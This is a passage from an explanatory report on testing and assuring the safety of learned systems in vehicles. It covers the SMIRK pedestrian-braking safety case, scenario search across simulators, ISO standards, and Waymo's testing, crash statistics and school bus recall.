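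The US regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), set out its approach in *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (2024). It distinguishes systems that are fixed after training from those that keep learning, and favours introducing AI gradually, starting with lower-risk uses. The roadmap does not create certification requirements.

It is unclear whether any of this has led to an approved product. A background note in CAPA's *EASA opens consultation on artificial intelligence concept paper* cites EASA's AI programme manager, Guillaume Soudain, as saying a system for detecting other aircraft might be certified in early 2026. EASA's summary of its AI work for a conference that September mentions no such approval.

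## A pedestrian emergency brake with a neural network

Nobody can define a pedestrian or a runway in pixels, but car engineers still have to argue that their camera systems are safe. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) describes SMIRK, an open research system that brakes for pedestrians. Its developers have published the code, the data and a complete safety case for its neural network. Such openness is rare, and the project's industrial partners worried so much about liability that the team removed most traces of who had contributed what.

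SMIRK runs only in the Pro-SiVIC simulator. A radar detects objects ahead and calculates the time to collision, which is how long the car would take to hit an object if neither changed speed or direction. When that time falls below four seconds, a network called YOLOv5s, with about 7.5 million weights, draws a box around any pedestrian it detects in the latest camera picture. An out-of-distribution monitor then checks whether the picture resembles the training data, and a few handwritten rules discard impossible results, such as a pedestrian in mid-air. If the detection passes every check, the car brakes as hard as it can.

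The ODD is very simple. It covers country roads in clear daylight, at speeds up to 70 kilometres per hour, with no other traffic and at most one pedestrian.

The team followed AMLAS, a method from the University of York for building the safety case of a learned component. Its six stages cover scope, requirements, data, training, verification and deployment. Each stage ends with an argument, and 34 documents, datasets and other pieces of evidence support the whole case. AMLAS sets out what evidence to produce, but the developers decide how much is enough.

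### From two hazards to a set of percentages

The developers identified two hazards. SMIRK can miss a pedestrian, which can be fatal, though the driver can still brake. It can also brake for a pedestrian who isn't there, which they call ghost braking, and the driver can do almost nothing about that. *Exploring the Assessment List for Trustworthy AI* (2021), an earlier paper on SMIRK, identifies rear-end collisions as the danger of ghost braking.

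The whole system must brake if and only if a collision with a pedestrian is imminent. The developers split this into two requirements for the network. It must recognise pedestrians whenever the time to collision is below four seconds, and it must reject false detections that do not resemble the training data. The second requirement is only a substitute for "brake only for pedestrians", because a shop mannequin may closely resemble the training data and a real person in unusual clothes may not.

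The next step was to set numerical requirements for the network. Within 80 metres, it must recognise 93% of pedestrians, make no more than one false detection per 1,000 pictures, and place each pedestrian within 50 centimetres of the true position. Within 50 metres, it may miss no more than 7% of pedestrians. It must also process ten pictures a second. The 80-metre limit fits the ODD, because a car at 70 kilometres per hour travels 78 metres in four seconds.

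A further requirement concerns runs of five consecutive pictures. In 99% of these runs, the network may miss the pedestrian at most once. This is stricter than it looks. If the network missed 7% of pictures independently, the chance of two or more misses in a run would be

1 − 0.93⁵ − 5 × 0.07 × 0.93⁴,

or about 4%, which is four times the limit.

Borg and colleagues took the 93% from an example in the AMLAS guidance and adapted most of the other limits from earlier papers. They didn't calculate SMIRK's limits from an allowed failure rate for the vehicle, whereas Pai's target for the "no entry" signs started from one for the aircraft. Meeting SMIRK's limits therefore doesn't show that the remaining risk is acceptable.

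### Examples in place of a definition

The requirements are percentages because labelled examples take the place of a definition of "pedestrian", and engineers can only count the network's mistakes on those examples. The choice of examples therefore affects safety, so the team wrote 20 requirements for the data. For instance, the pictures must show pedestrians at distances from 10 to 100 metres and speeds from 0 to 15 kilometres per hour. The box marking each pedestrian may be at most 10% too large in any direction.

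Scripts then generated the pictures. The simulator offered eight suitable human figures. Each figure crosses the road from either side at four speeds, seven angles and ten distances, which makes 560 scenarios, and moves along the road in another 56. The eight figures together give 4,928 scenarios. The team added 100 scenarios with spheres, cubes, cones, pyramids and cylinders, for which the car should not brake.

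A percentage measured on these pictures is an average over a designed set, not the chance of detecting someone on a real road. The team roughly matched the mix of men, women and children to that of pedestrians killed in Sweden, with some extra women to avoid bias. A different mix could change the result even with the same network.

The team also used different figures for training and final testing. The network trained on two men and a woman in casual or business clothes, while the final test, run by engineers from a separate firm, used a businesswoman, a child and a male road worker. This is a good way to find out whether the network copes with new people, but the 208,884 test pictures show only three. Even if someone had picked the three at random and the network had recognised them all, it could still fail on up to 63% of figures, since a network with that failure rate would recognise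 all three about 5% of the time (0.37³ ≈ 0.05).

### Results by distance and by slice

A detection counts as correct if the area shared by the network's box and the true box, divided by the total area they cover, is at least 0.5. Suppose the true box around a pedestrian is 20 pixels wide and 50 high. If the network draws a box of the same size 5 pixels to the side, the ratio is 750/1,250, or 0.6. If the box is 8 pixels to the side, the ratio is 600/1,400, or 0.43, and the result counts as a false detection even though the network found the pedestrian.

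The table shows the results of the final test.

| Requirement | Limit | Network alone | With monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection rate within 80 m | at least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Miss rate within 50 m | at most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False detections per picture within 80 m | at most 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| Runs of five pictures with two or more misses | at most 1% | 0.13% | 2.3% |

The largest position error was 12.8 centimetres, well within the limit. The detection rates understate performance because Borg and colleagues divided by all the pictures, including 5,880 with no pedestrian. The network alone found the pedestrian in 99.9% of the pictures that contain one, and the network with the monitor did so in 98.0%.

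With the monitor, SMIRK fails the requirement on runs of five pictures, although Borg and colleagues conclude that it meets every requirement. It missed the pedestrian at least twice in 2.3% of runs. The requirement's text allows only 1%, but their results use a limit of 3%. The misses also come in clusters. The system missed the pedestrian in about 2% of pictures, and if those misses were independent, only about 0.4% of runs would contain two or more, about a sixth of the actual figure.

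Averages can also hide a weakness that affects few pictures, so the testers repeated the analysis on slices of the data, such as running pedestrians, women, or people close to the car. The results were worst for people only partly in view at the edge of the picture. The network alone missed 16% of them, and the network with the monitor missed 22%. A person stepping into the camera's view looks like this, but such pictures make up only 0.5% of the test set.

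### What the monitor's false alarms cost

SMIRK's monitor is a second neural network, an autoencoder. It compresses the part of the picture inside the detected box to about 3% of its original size, then redraws it from the compressed version. It was trained only on SMIRK's training pictures, so it should redraw familiar things well and unfamiliar things badly. If the average squared difference between the original and the copy exceeds 0.004, SMIRK ignores the detection and does not brake. SMIRK does not use the monitor for objects within 10 metres of the car, where it could not reliably distinguish cylinders from people.

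Without the monitor, the network made 330 false detections within 80 metres. About half were pyramids, and the rest were mostly children whose boxes did not overlap well enough. The monitor rejected all the pyramids and cubes and left only 23 false detections. But it also rejected 2,762 correct detections, all within 50 metres of the car.

| Figure in the final test | Pictures | Missed by network alone | Missed with monitor |
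|---|---|---|---|
| Businesswoman | 67,569 | 74 | 87 |
| Child | 67,534 | 4,126 | 4,329 |
| Road worker | 67,609 | 54 | 2,600 |

Most of the missed children were more than 80 metres away, where the requirements do not apply. The road worker is more worrying, because the network recognised him almost every time but the monitor then rejected the detections, and because road workers are among the people most likely to be standing in a road. The likely reason for the rejections is that nobody in the training pictures wore work clothes.

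In uncertain cases, TaxiNet's monitor could stop the aircraft, but SMIRK has no response that is always safe, because it is dangerous to brake for a harmless object and also dangerous not to brake for a person. The developers chose to leave the decision to the driver, which works only if the driver is paying attention.

They also decided that an object stays rejected once the monitor rejects it. This prevents ghost braking very effectively. The camera takes 40 pictures in four seconds, so without this rule, a cone with an independent 5% chance of passing the monitor each time would pass at least once in 87% of encounters. The drawback is that one wrong rejection rules out braking for that pedestrian, whereas without the rule the system would get another chance a tenth of a second later.

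Whether the monitor is worth using depends on how often a car meets pedestrians and how often it meets other objects. The monitor removed false detections from roughly 3% of the pictures without a pedestrian and correct detections from about 2% of those with one. Engineers can't estimate how often a car meets each from the test set, because 97% of its pictures contain a pedestrian. They would need data from real driving, such as the mileage of driverless taxis.

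### Covering combinations of conditions

Tests on single pictures don't show whether the car stops in time, so the team also tested the closed loop. They divided each condition into classes: six human figures, five walking directions, and three classes each for starting side, distance, walking speed and car speed. That gives 6 × 5 × 3⁴, or 2,430 combinations.

To avoid testing every full combination, they used pairwise testing, which covers every pair of classes at least once. The idea is that many failures depend on only one or two conditions. The tests can miss a failure that needs three, such as one that occurs only when the pedestrian is a child, is running and comes from the left.

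Borg and colleagues report that 25 scenarios were enough to cover every pair, but this can't be right, because six pedestrian figures and five directions of movement already make 30 pairs and each scenario covers only one of them. The published list covers 21 of those 30. Only one scenario has a pedestrian, the businesswoman, moving straight towards the car.

SMIRK started braking at the first opportunity in all 25 scenarios and avoided a collision in 23. It also passed when the team varied the numbers by up to 10%, and it never braked for a cube, sphere, cone or pyramid. The two collisions count as passes because the tests require SMIRK to brake, not to stop in time. In one, the pedestrian started 15 metres away and the car slowed from 11 to 3.1 metres per second. In the other, the businesswoman ran towards the car from 20 metres away, and the car slowed only from 16 to 15.99 metres per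 second before hitting her. Braking at the same rate as in the first collision would have slowed the car by about 4 metres per second, so the short distance alone probably doesn't explain the result.

### Searching for a collision

Testing with a fixed list of scenarios finds only the failures that occur in those scenarios. *Testing Advanced Driver Assistance Systems using Multi-objective Search and Neural Networks* (Ben Abdessalem, Nejati and colleagues, 2016) instead uses an optimiser to choose scenarios for testing PeVi, an industrial pedestrian-warning system on which SMIRK's design is based. The search found possible errors that experts had missed when they tested by hand.

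Borg, Ben Abdessalem and colleagues (2020), in *Digital Twins Are Not Monozygotic*, repeated the search in two simulators, PreScan and Pro-SiVIC. It works like this:

1. Start with ten scenarios. Each consists of five numbers: the car's speed, the pedestrian's distance ahead, distance to the side, direction and speed.
2. Simulate each scenario and record the smallest distance between car and pedestrian, the smallest distance between the pedestrian and a warning zone in front of the car, and the shortest time to collision.
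3. Keep the most dangerous scenarios, which are those with the lowest scores.
4. Mix the numbers of two good scenarios to make new ones, shift some of the numbers at random, and go back to step 2. Stop after 150 minutes.

The third step needs a rule for comparing scenarios whose scores are in different units, such as metres and seconds. One scenario beats another only if it is no worse on any score and better on at least one. For example, using only two scores, suppose scenario A comes within 1 metre and 0.8 seconds of a collision, and scenario B comes within 2 metres and 0.4 seconds. Neither beats the other, so the search keeps both. A scenario that comes within 3 metres and 1 second loses to both.

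A scenario can be dangerous even if PeVi gives a warning, so Borg and colleagues counted a safety violation only if there was a collision or near miss and PeVi had not detected the pedestrian. In each simulator, 40 searches produced 400 scenarios, of which 229 were violations in PreScan and 236 in Pro-SiVIC.

They then ran each simulator's scenarios in the other. Only 78 of the 229 violations found in PreScan recurred in Pro-SiVIC, while 212 of the 236 found in Pro-SiVIC recurred in PreScan. Often the car and the pedestrian didn't come as close in the second simulator, because it modelled their movements differently. A car speed of 72 kilometres per hour or more was the only condition that consistently led to failure in both.

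Later work has mostly tried to make the search faster or broader. *A Survey on Automated Driving System Testing* (2022) calls search-based testing one of the most widely adopted methods for whole driving systems but notes that simulation can be slow and expensive. The 2016 study had trained small networks to predict the scores, so the search could skip simulations unlikely to be useful. In *Testing Vision-Based Control Systems Using Learnable Evolutionary Algorithms* (2018), Ben Abdessalem, Nejati and colleagues added a step that learns which regions of the search space are dangerous. Their method found 78% more distinct critical scenarios than an ordinary search. *Efficient and Effective Generation of Test Cases for Pedestrian Detection* (2021) tested Baidu's Apollo driving software and included weather and lighting among the variables. *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving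 Systems Testing* (2025) uses several simulators in the search to find failures that do not depend on just one.

SMIRK's own safety case does not use search. Borg and colleagues think a safety argument should start with a systematic grid of scenarios, and that searches can then help find weaknesses to fix. This order is sensible because a grid shows which conditions the team has tried.

### Simulated and real pictures

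If two simulators disagree about the same scenario, at least one is wrong about the real world. The 151 violations that disappeared in Pro-SiVIC therefore show that results from a single simulator are unreliable, even on a straight road with one car and one pedestrian, though they don't show which simulator is closer to reality.

For SMIRK, the gap affects false detections most. Its pictures contain only what a script puts there, and the background hardly changes apart from drifting clouds. A real road has bins, posters and shadows, any of which the network might mistake for a person. The simulated radar is also too simple, because it gives every pedestrian the same signal and every other object a different one.

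AMLAS requires an argument that the test platform represents the platform on which the system will operate. SMIRK satisfies this easily because it is tested and operated in the same simulator. For a real car, this could be the hardest claim in the safety case to support. Ullrich and colleagues recommend repeatedly improving the simulator and the driving system together as real tests reveal differences between them.

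### The dispute over neuron coverage

Unlike slices and combinations, which describe road situations, neuron coverage measures the share of a network's neurons that the tests activate. Researchers disagree about whether it helps. *DeepXplore* (2017) argued for it by showing that a few test inputs could run all of a network's code while activating less than 34% of its neurons. This shows that neuron coverage is harder to achieve than code coverage, but it does not show that neuron coverage finds more faults.

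It isn't always hard to achieve either. *Towards Improved Testing For Deep Learning* reached 100% with just two inputs on a small network for handwritten digits, because most of the network's neurons respond to almost any input.

Finer measures make full coverage harder to reach. One divides the range of values that each neuron produced in training into equal sections and counts how many of these sections the tests reach. If a neuron ranged from 0 to 10 and there are ten sections, tests that produce values in seven of them score 70%. Another measure counts values outside the range, such as 12. But a value of 12 could come from a picture outside the ODD, so testers could raise this score with pictures that the system never has to handle.

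Usman, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *An Overview of Structural Coverage Metrics for Testing Neural Networks*, presented a tool that calculates six of these measures and tried it on several networks, including TaxiNet. *Towards Understanding Deep Learning Model in Image Recognition via Coverage Test* (2025) still justifies the measures by analogy with ordinary software, where running more of the code makes a test more likely to find a fault. The analogy is weak because a programming mistake is in particular lines of code, while a network's output depends on thousands of neurons at once, each of which can work normally on an image that the network gets wrong. SMIRK's requirements don't include neuron coverage.

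### What three ISO standards ask for

SMIRK's developers chose testing over proof because formal methods are less mature for networks as complex as YOLOv5. Road vehicle standards largely leave that choice to developers.

| Standard | Danger it covers | What it asks of a learned component | What it leaves to the developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262:2018 | Faults in hardware and software | Hazard analysis, traceable requirements, independent safety mechanisms | How to apply rules written for ordinary code to a trained network |
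| ISO 21448:2022 (SOTIF) | Harm when nothing has broken | Tests of known dangerous scenarios, a search for unknown ones, an estimate of the remaining risk | Which evidence to collect and how much is enough |
| ISO/PAS 8800:2024 | Errors of AI components | Safety requirements for the model and its data, and monitoring in use | How to turn an acceptable risk for the vehicle into error rates for the network |

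ISO 26262 only partly fits a trained network. *A review on AI Safety in highly automated driving* lists problems including incomplete training data, rules meant for ordinary code and, less obviously, hazards that learned systems can create without any malfunction, through the way people use them. SMIRK's developers rated a missed pedestrian as easy for the driver to control, but a driver who comes to trust the system may stop watching the road.

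The standard also requires independent safety mechanisms. *Taming Silent Failures* (2025) argues that a run-time monitor can serve as one if it detects enough of the AI component's failures and puts the vehicle in a safe state. SMIRK's monitor would be a weak example, because it was trained on the same pictures as the network it checks and has no safe state to put the vehicle in.

Under ISO 21448, engineers assess the risk from each weakness they find. If the risk is too high, they change the system or restrict its use, and then test again. In SMIRK, for example, the network performs poorly on children at long range because they fill only a few pixels, and the team recorded this as a known weakness.

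ISO/PAS 8800 appeared two years after SMIRK's safety case and adds a development cycle for AI components to the other two standards. According to *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026), engineers should derive the requirements for an AI component from several sources, including the range of possible inputs and any weaknesses found in use. *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (2025) applies ISO/PAS 8800 to a network that estimates a battery's charge, and finds that it and ISO 26262 are enough for a system without complex sensors. A camera system like SMIRK also needs ISO 21448.

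ISO/PAS 8800, the newest standard, is also incomplete. *I'm Sorry Driver, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That* (2026) concludes that neither it nor ISO 21448 yet deals fully with language models in cars. A more basic gap affects ordinary camera networks too. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) points out that ISO/PAS 8800 assumes someone has already translated the acceptable risk for the vehicle into error rates for each component. Nobody has done this for cars that drive themselves but may ask a person to take over. Even for SMIRK, a much simpler system, the developers had to take their 93% figure from elsewhere.

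## Driverless taxis

SMIRK brakes only in a simulator and leaves the rest of the driving to a person, whereas a driverless taxi does all the driving within its ODD and can't hand over to a person in an emergency. This makes it a Level 4 system on the car industry's scale of automation. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet, runs such taxis in several US cities and publishes its test methods and crash data.

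### The mileage problem

The most direct evidence of safety would be a long record of driving without harm. In 2016 Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, calculated how long that record would have to be. In 2013, 1.09 people died on US roads for every 100 million miles driven. Setting the 3/*n* bound equal to that rate gives

*n* = 3 / (1.09 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 275 million miles.

Driverless cars would have to travel about 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that they are no deadlier than human drivers. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) puts the human rate since 2014 at roughly 1.1 to 1.4 deaths per 100 million miles, which lowers the required distance only to between 214 and 273 million miles.

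This is the best case, because it assumes that nobody dies. Kalra and Paddock calculate that measuring a death rate to within 20% would require observing about 96 deaths. At the human rate, that would take 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same fleet. Injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so a few million miles without an injury would be enough for the simpler test.

Developers therefore can't prove by driving, before release, that their cars kill fewer people. They need tests that provide more information per mile.

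BMW gets more from its data by measuring components separately. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* describes its approach to a Level 3 system, which drives in motorway traffic jams but may ask the driver to take over. In one simplified example, the car brakes if at least two of its three sensors (a camera, a radar and a laser scanner) detect a pedestrian. In 1,000 encounters, the sensors miss the pedestrian 0, 1 and 2 times. The engineers add one miss to each count and two encounters to the total, so that no estimate is zero, and get miss rates of 1/1002, 2/1002 and 3/1002. The chance that at least two sensors miss the same pedestrian is then about

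(1 × 2 + 1 × 3 + 2 × 3) / 1002² ≈ 1.1 × 10⁻⁵.

Testing the system as a single unit would take about 100,000 encounters to support the same figure. This reduction in testing depends on the sensors failing independently. If heavy rain blinded two of them in one of every 1,000 encounters, the true failure rate would be about 90 times higher.

### Scenario tests and a model driver

Scenario-based testing puts the driving system in situations chosen because they are dangerous, instead of having it drive ordinary miles. *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (Kusano, Beatty and colleagues, 2022) describes one of Waymo's programmes, which tests how the system responds when someone else does something surprising, such as running a red light. Other tests cover sensor failures.

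Waymo's engineers collect scenarios from records of human crashes and near-crashes, from the company's test drives, and from experts who know the system and its ODD. They stage many of these scenarios on a test track and record what the car's sensors pick up. They can then replay the recordings, with real sensor noise, in simulation to test each new version of the software. They also simulate the sensor data for situations that are hard to stage. They check the simulated results with further runs on the track.

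Each scenario has many possible versions. If the scenario is another driver running a red light, engineers could vary that car's speed, when it enters the junction and how much of it a parked van hides. Waymo can't run every combination in the several weeks it has to evaluate a new version of the software.

The tests also need a pass mark, since some crashes are unavoidable. Waymo compares its system with a computer model of a driver who is sober and looking at the danger when it arises. Nobody drives this attentively all the time. The model's reaction time and evasive manoeuvres come from data on human drivers. Waymo simulates braking, swerving left and swerving right, and counts whichever works best, although a real driver would have to choose one. In reconstructions of real fatal crashes, the model driver reduced the risk of serious injury by 84% when responding to someone else's mistake.

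Waymo groups scenarios by the type of conflict and by who else is involved, then compares its system with the model on collisions and the risk of serious injury in each group. It doesn't require the system to beat the model in every scenario. Like the slices in SMIRK's tests, these groups can reveal a weakness, for example with cyclists, that a good overall score would hide.

The scenarios aren't weighted by how often they occur on real roads, so the results can't be converted into a crash rate. Outsiders also can't judge how complete the set is, because *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020) describes the specific scenarios and measures as proprietary.

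Waymo used these tests to prepare its driverless services in Phoenix and San Francisco. In a related study, it reconstructed fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, and simulated its system in place of the human drivers. Waymo reports that the system avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the conflict, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. The first test is easier, because software that obeys the speed limit and is never drunk would not start many of these conflicts. The 82% isn't directly comparable with the model driver's 84%, which measures injury risk instead of collisions.

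A model of how drivers react to danger is also little help in judging how fast a car should have been going beforehand. On 23 January 2026, a Waymo taxi struck a child who ran into the road near her school in Santa Monica, leaving her with minor injuries. Blad (2026), in *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities*, quotes Waymo's defence that the car braked from about 17 miles per hour to under 6, whereas Waymo's model predicts that an attentive driver would have hit her at about 14. But braking distance grows with the square of speed. With equally hard braking over the same distance, a car that had been doing 15 would have stopped before reaching her, because 15² is less than 17² − 6². The US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), is examining how the cars are meant to behave near schools at drop-off and pick-up times.

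### Making rare dangers common

Simulating ordinary traffic would give a crash rate, but nearly all the computing time would go on miles in which nothing happens. *Dense Reinforcement Learning for Safety Validation of Autonomous Vehicles* (Feng et al., 2023) uses importance sampling, which makes dangerous events more frequent and then corrects the result for the increase.

Suppose another driver cuts in dangerously once every 100,000 miles, and the software crashes in 2% of those cases. The true rate is one crash per 5 million miles. Now let the simulator produce the same cut-in every 10 miles, which is 10,000 times too often. In 10,000 simulated miles there will be about 1,000 cut-ins and 20 crashes. Each crash counts as only 1/10,000 of a crash, so the total is 0.002 crashes in 10,000 miles, or one per 5 million. In general,

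estimated rate = (1/*n*) · Σ *p*(*x*)/*q*(*x*), summed over the runs *x* that end in a crash,

where *n* is the number of runs (here, miles), *p*(*x*) is the probability of run *x* in real traffic and *q*(*x*) is its probability in the simulator.

The correction becomes unstable when the simulator changes too much, because the corrections for each moment in a run multiply. Changing the probabilities at 100 moments by a factor of 1.1 each could change the run's weight by a factor of about 14,000, so a few unusual runs could dominate the estimate. Feng and colleagues therefore trained the surrounding cars to behave differently only at the moments that matter for a crash. They report that this made testing 1,000 to 100,000 times faster.

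The accuracy of the estimate depends on the traffic model. If real drivers cut in three times as often as the model assumes, the true crash rate from cut-ins is three times the estimate. The estimate also omits any danger that the simulator never produces, however common it is on real roads.

*TeraSim* (2025) gives one such estimate. In about 6,000 simulated test runs, Autoware, an open-source driving system, crashed 4.16 times per 1,000 miles, over 2,000 times the human rate used for comparison. The simulator gave the planning software perfect information about the car's surroundings, so camera errors caused none of the crashes. The rate, about one crash every 240 miles, is so high that unrealistic simulated traffic may explain some of it, but only tests on real roads could show how much.

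### What 271 million miles show

Once the taxis are in service, the evidence for their safety comes from counting crashes rather than predicting them. By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver, almost exactly the distance that Kalra and Paddock calculated. Waymo compares its crashes, which it must report to NHTSA, with police records of crashes involving human-driven cars in the same areas. The comparison leaves out motorways, where Waymo's cars have driven relatively little.

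| Worst outcome of the crash | Human rate per million miles | Waymo's rate per million miles | Reduction | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.21 | 0.01 | 95% | 85–99% |
| Any reported injury | 3.77 | 0.67 | 82% | 79–85% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 1.61 | 0.29 | 82% | 77–85% |

We calculated the ranges in the last column from the numbers of Waymo crashes that these figures imply (about 3, 183 and 80), treating the human rates as exact. Three serious crashes is so few that a fleet averaging anywhere from 0.6 to 8.8 over this distance could plausibly have had that number. Human drivers would have had about 58, so even an average of 8.8 would be a large improvement.

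The benefit varies with the type of crash. Waymo had 96% fewer injury crashes between vehicles at junctions than human drivers did, but only 48% fewer rear-end injury crashes. As a result, junction crashes make up about 8% of Waymo's injury crashes, compared with 39% for human drivers, while rear-end crashes make up 48%, compared with 17%. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) uses such shares to compare all the operators that report to NHTSA, because the method needs no mileage data. However, an operator can have a higher share of one type of crash than human drivers and still have a lower rate, as Waymo does for rear-end crashes.

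These are company figures, but the crash reports are public and researchers can repeat the calculation. The method is based on peer-reviewed papers, the latest of which covers 56.7 million miles.

### Objections to the comparison

One dispute is over which human drivers to compare driverless taxis with. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a post to a mailing list of safety engineers, Philip Koopman objects to comparing cars that work in low-risk conditions with averages for human drivers that include high-risk conditions. Quartz (2026) reports that analysts have a similar concern, because Waymo's cars use only urban roads that the company has mapped in advance.

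Waymo replies that it weights the human crash rate by where its cars drive, so it compares taxis that drive mostly in a busy city centre with other cars there. The mileage data don't allow the same correction for time of day. The human average also includes drunk drivers and people in old cars. Waymo says nobody knows how many miles sober, attentive people drive, so it can't calculate a crash rate for them.

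Newer cars explain little of the gap in injury claims between Waymo and human drivers. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises a study of 25.3 million Waymo miles, in which injury claims were 92% lower than for all human drivers and 90% lower than for people in recent cars with driver assistance. Waymo took part in the study with the insurer Swiss Re, so it isn't fully independent, but insurance claims don't depend on whether someone called the police.

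Unreported crashes affect the comparison more, because Waymo reports even minor contact, whereas US drivers don't report about 32% of injury crashes to the police. Waymo raises the human injury rate to allow for this. Without that adjustment, the human rate would fall from 3.77 to about 2.56, and Waymo's reduction would fall from 82% to 74%. The human rate would have to be more than five times too high to eliminate the difference. None of the known problems causes an error nearly that large, so Waymo's cars very probably injure fewer people per mile on these streets than the average driver does.

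The data provide much less evidence about deaths. At the national rate in Kalra and Paddock's report, human drivers would cause about three deaths over 271.3 million miles. Even a fleet with no deaths over that distance would fall just short of the 95% threshold. Waymo doesn't report deaths separately because it doesn't yet have enough miles to show a significant difference. It counts them with serious injuries, which are more common, but a system could in principle prevent many serious injuries and few deaths.

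The software also keeps changing, which breaks one of the assumptions behind the 3/*n* bound. Waymo answers that safety researchers commonly pool different versions of a technology and that recent miles dominate its total. Its cars drove roughly 100 million of the 271.3 million miles in the first half of 2026. The reduction in injury crashes has also been stable, at 80% after 7.1 million miles and 82% now. This is good evidence about the company's development process, but it doesn't establish that the next release will be safe. If a release stayed in use for a month at the recent mileage, human drivers would have about 3.5 serious crashes over the same distance, which is too few to reveal a moderate decline in safety. Waymo relies on tests before release to detect such a decline.

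Koopman also objects that a low average can hide places where the risk is concentrated, or negligent behaviour that rarely causes a crash. Waymo's cars provided an example in autumn 2025.

### School buses

US drivers must stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and stop sign extended. In September 2025, an Atlanta television station showed a Waymo taxi driving around one. According to ConsumerAffairs' *How do self-driving cars behave around school buses?*, Waymo said the car had approached from an angle where the lights and sign were not visible. NHTSA opened an investigation in October. The school district in Austin, Texas, then reported 19 violations since the start of the school year, including one in which a child was still crossing the road.

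Waymo updated its software by 17 November and in December formally recalled more than 3,000 vehicles. In KSAT's *Waymo recalls certain models after reports of vehicles not stopping* (2025), Waymo's safety chief claimed that the cars now did better than human drivers in this situation. But the violations continued, and by late January Austin had counted 23.

One of these incidents, on 12 January, had a different cause. Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026) summarises the preliminary findings of US accident investigators. The car stopped correctly and sent a remote employee a query about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The employee answered "No", and the car drove past. Five other vehicles passed the bus, which supports Waymo's point that people break this law too, but one stop isn't enough to estimate how often they do.

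NHTSA has since opened a review of whether the recall worked. Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* reports that most of the incidents happened after Waymo said it had finished the update. Waymo says it has received no citations since March 2026.

The collision avoidance tests were poorly suited to finding this fault because they begin with a surprising action by someone else, and here the taxi itself created the danger. Scenarios based on crash records might not include it either, because passing a stopped school bus usually hurts nobody. NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* (2025) reports Waymo's statement that the problem had caused no injuries, so the crash statistics could not reveal it. One of Waymo's other test programmes may have included school buses, but if so, it didn't include the relevant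 cases, such as a bus seen from an angle or a wrong answer from the remote employee.

In October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi operated by Cruise, a General Motors company. The taxi braked, hit her and stopped. It did not recognise that she was underneath, so it then tried to pull over and dragged her about 6 metres. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits, and General Motors stopped funding the taxi service in December 2024.

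A test that ends when the car stops or hits something would miss the Cruise taxi dragging a pedestrian after the collision. Many of the Waymo school bus violations also happened after the car had slowed or stopped. The companies fared differently partly because of the harm done and partly because California's regulators accused Cruise of withholding video of the dragging.

### Who has to be convinced

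No US federal authority approves a driverless taxi before it carries passengers. Manufacturers certify for themselves that their vehicles meet federal standards, which cover equipment such as brakes and lights but include no driving test for the software. NHTSA acts afterwards, by collecting crash reports, investigating defects and, if necessary, ordering recalls. In the school bus case, the agency learned of the fault from a television report, after the cars had passed children. States can add their own conditions, and California requires permits.

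The European Union, Japan and many other countries use type approval under UN rules, so an authority has to approve a vehicle design before manufacturers can sell it. UN Regulation 157 covers automated lane keeping on motorways. UN working groups have also drafted a general regulation for automated driving systems, with June 2026 as the target for adoption. The draft requires an audited safety management system, a safety case, tests on tracks and roads, and monitoring in service. An authority could use such a process to check how a vehicle responds to school buses before it goes on sale, but only if someone there thought to ask about them.

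Two voluntary documents, ISO/TS 5083:2025 and UL 4600, help developers build the safety case. ISO/TS 5083 covers automated driving at Levels 3 and 4. *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (Chen, Elizebeth and colleagues, 2025) explains that ISO/TS 5083 extends ISO 26262 to cars whose driver is no longer the backup, and includes ideas from ISO 21448 and ISO/PAS 8800. UL 4600 lists topics that the safety case must address and requires an independent assessment, but it sets no maximum crash rate and lets the developer choose the tests. A company that follows both documents must still decide for itself what level of safety is sufficient.

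### End-to-end learned drivers

Some companies now train a single "end-to-end" network to turn camera images into steering and braking. Wayve, a British company that develops such systems, worked with the University of Warwick on Chen and colleagues' framework. Chen and colleagues argue that developers can't justify an end-to-end system by standards alone, because no validated standards for it exist yet.

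Some of the methods described above can't be used on an end-to-end network. *TeraSim* could test Autoware's planning separately because that software accepts a list of surrounding objects. An end-to-end network accepts only sensor data, so a simulator has to generate realistic images for every moment. BMW's calculation needs separate components with their own failure rates, which a single network doesn't have. Tests of the complete car, such as Waymo's scenarios, still work, so the safety argument has to rely on them more.

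Corrections are also harder to check in an end-to-end system. In a conventional system, engineers could change the rule for school buses and leave the rest of the code alone. In an end-to-end system, they would add examples of school buses and retrain the network, which can change how it behaves at any junction. Ullrich and colleagues warn that retraining invalidates earlier validation. The engineers would therefore have to repeat the full set of scenarios after every correction.

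Chen and colleagues propose a safety case that records objections alongside the evidence. They divide the work into requirements, testing and use on the road, and examine the people, machines, methods, materials, measurements and environment involved in each. Every claim can carry a "defeater", a reason why it might be false. Someone has to think of each defeater, and the developers must then either refute it or accept it as a remaining risk. For the claim that a taxi stops for school buses, one defeater would be that the car can't detect the stop sign from the side, and another that a remote employee may give the wrong answer.

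## Learned robots working next to people

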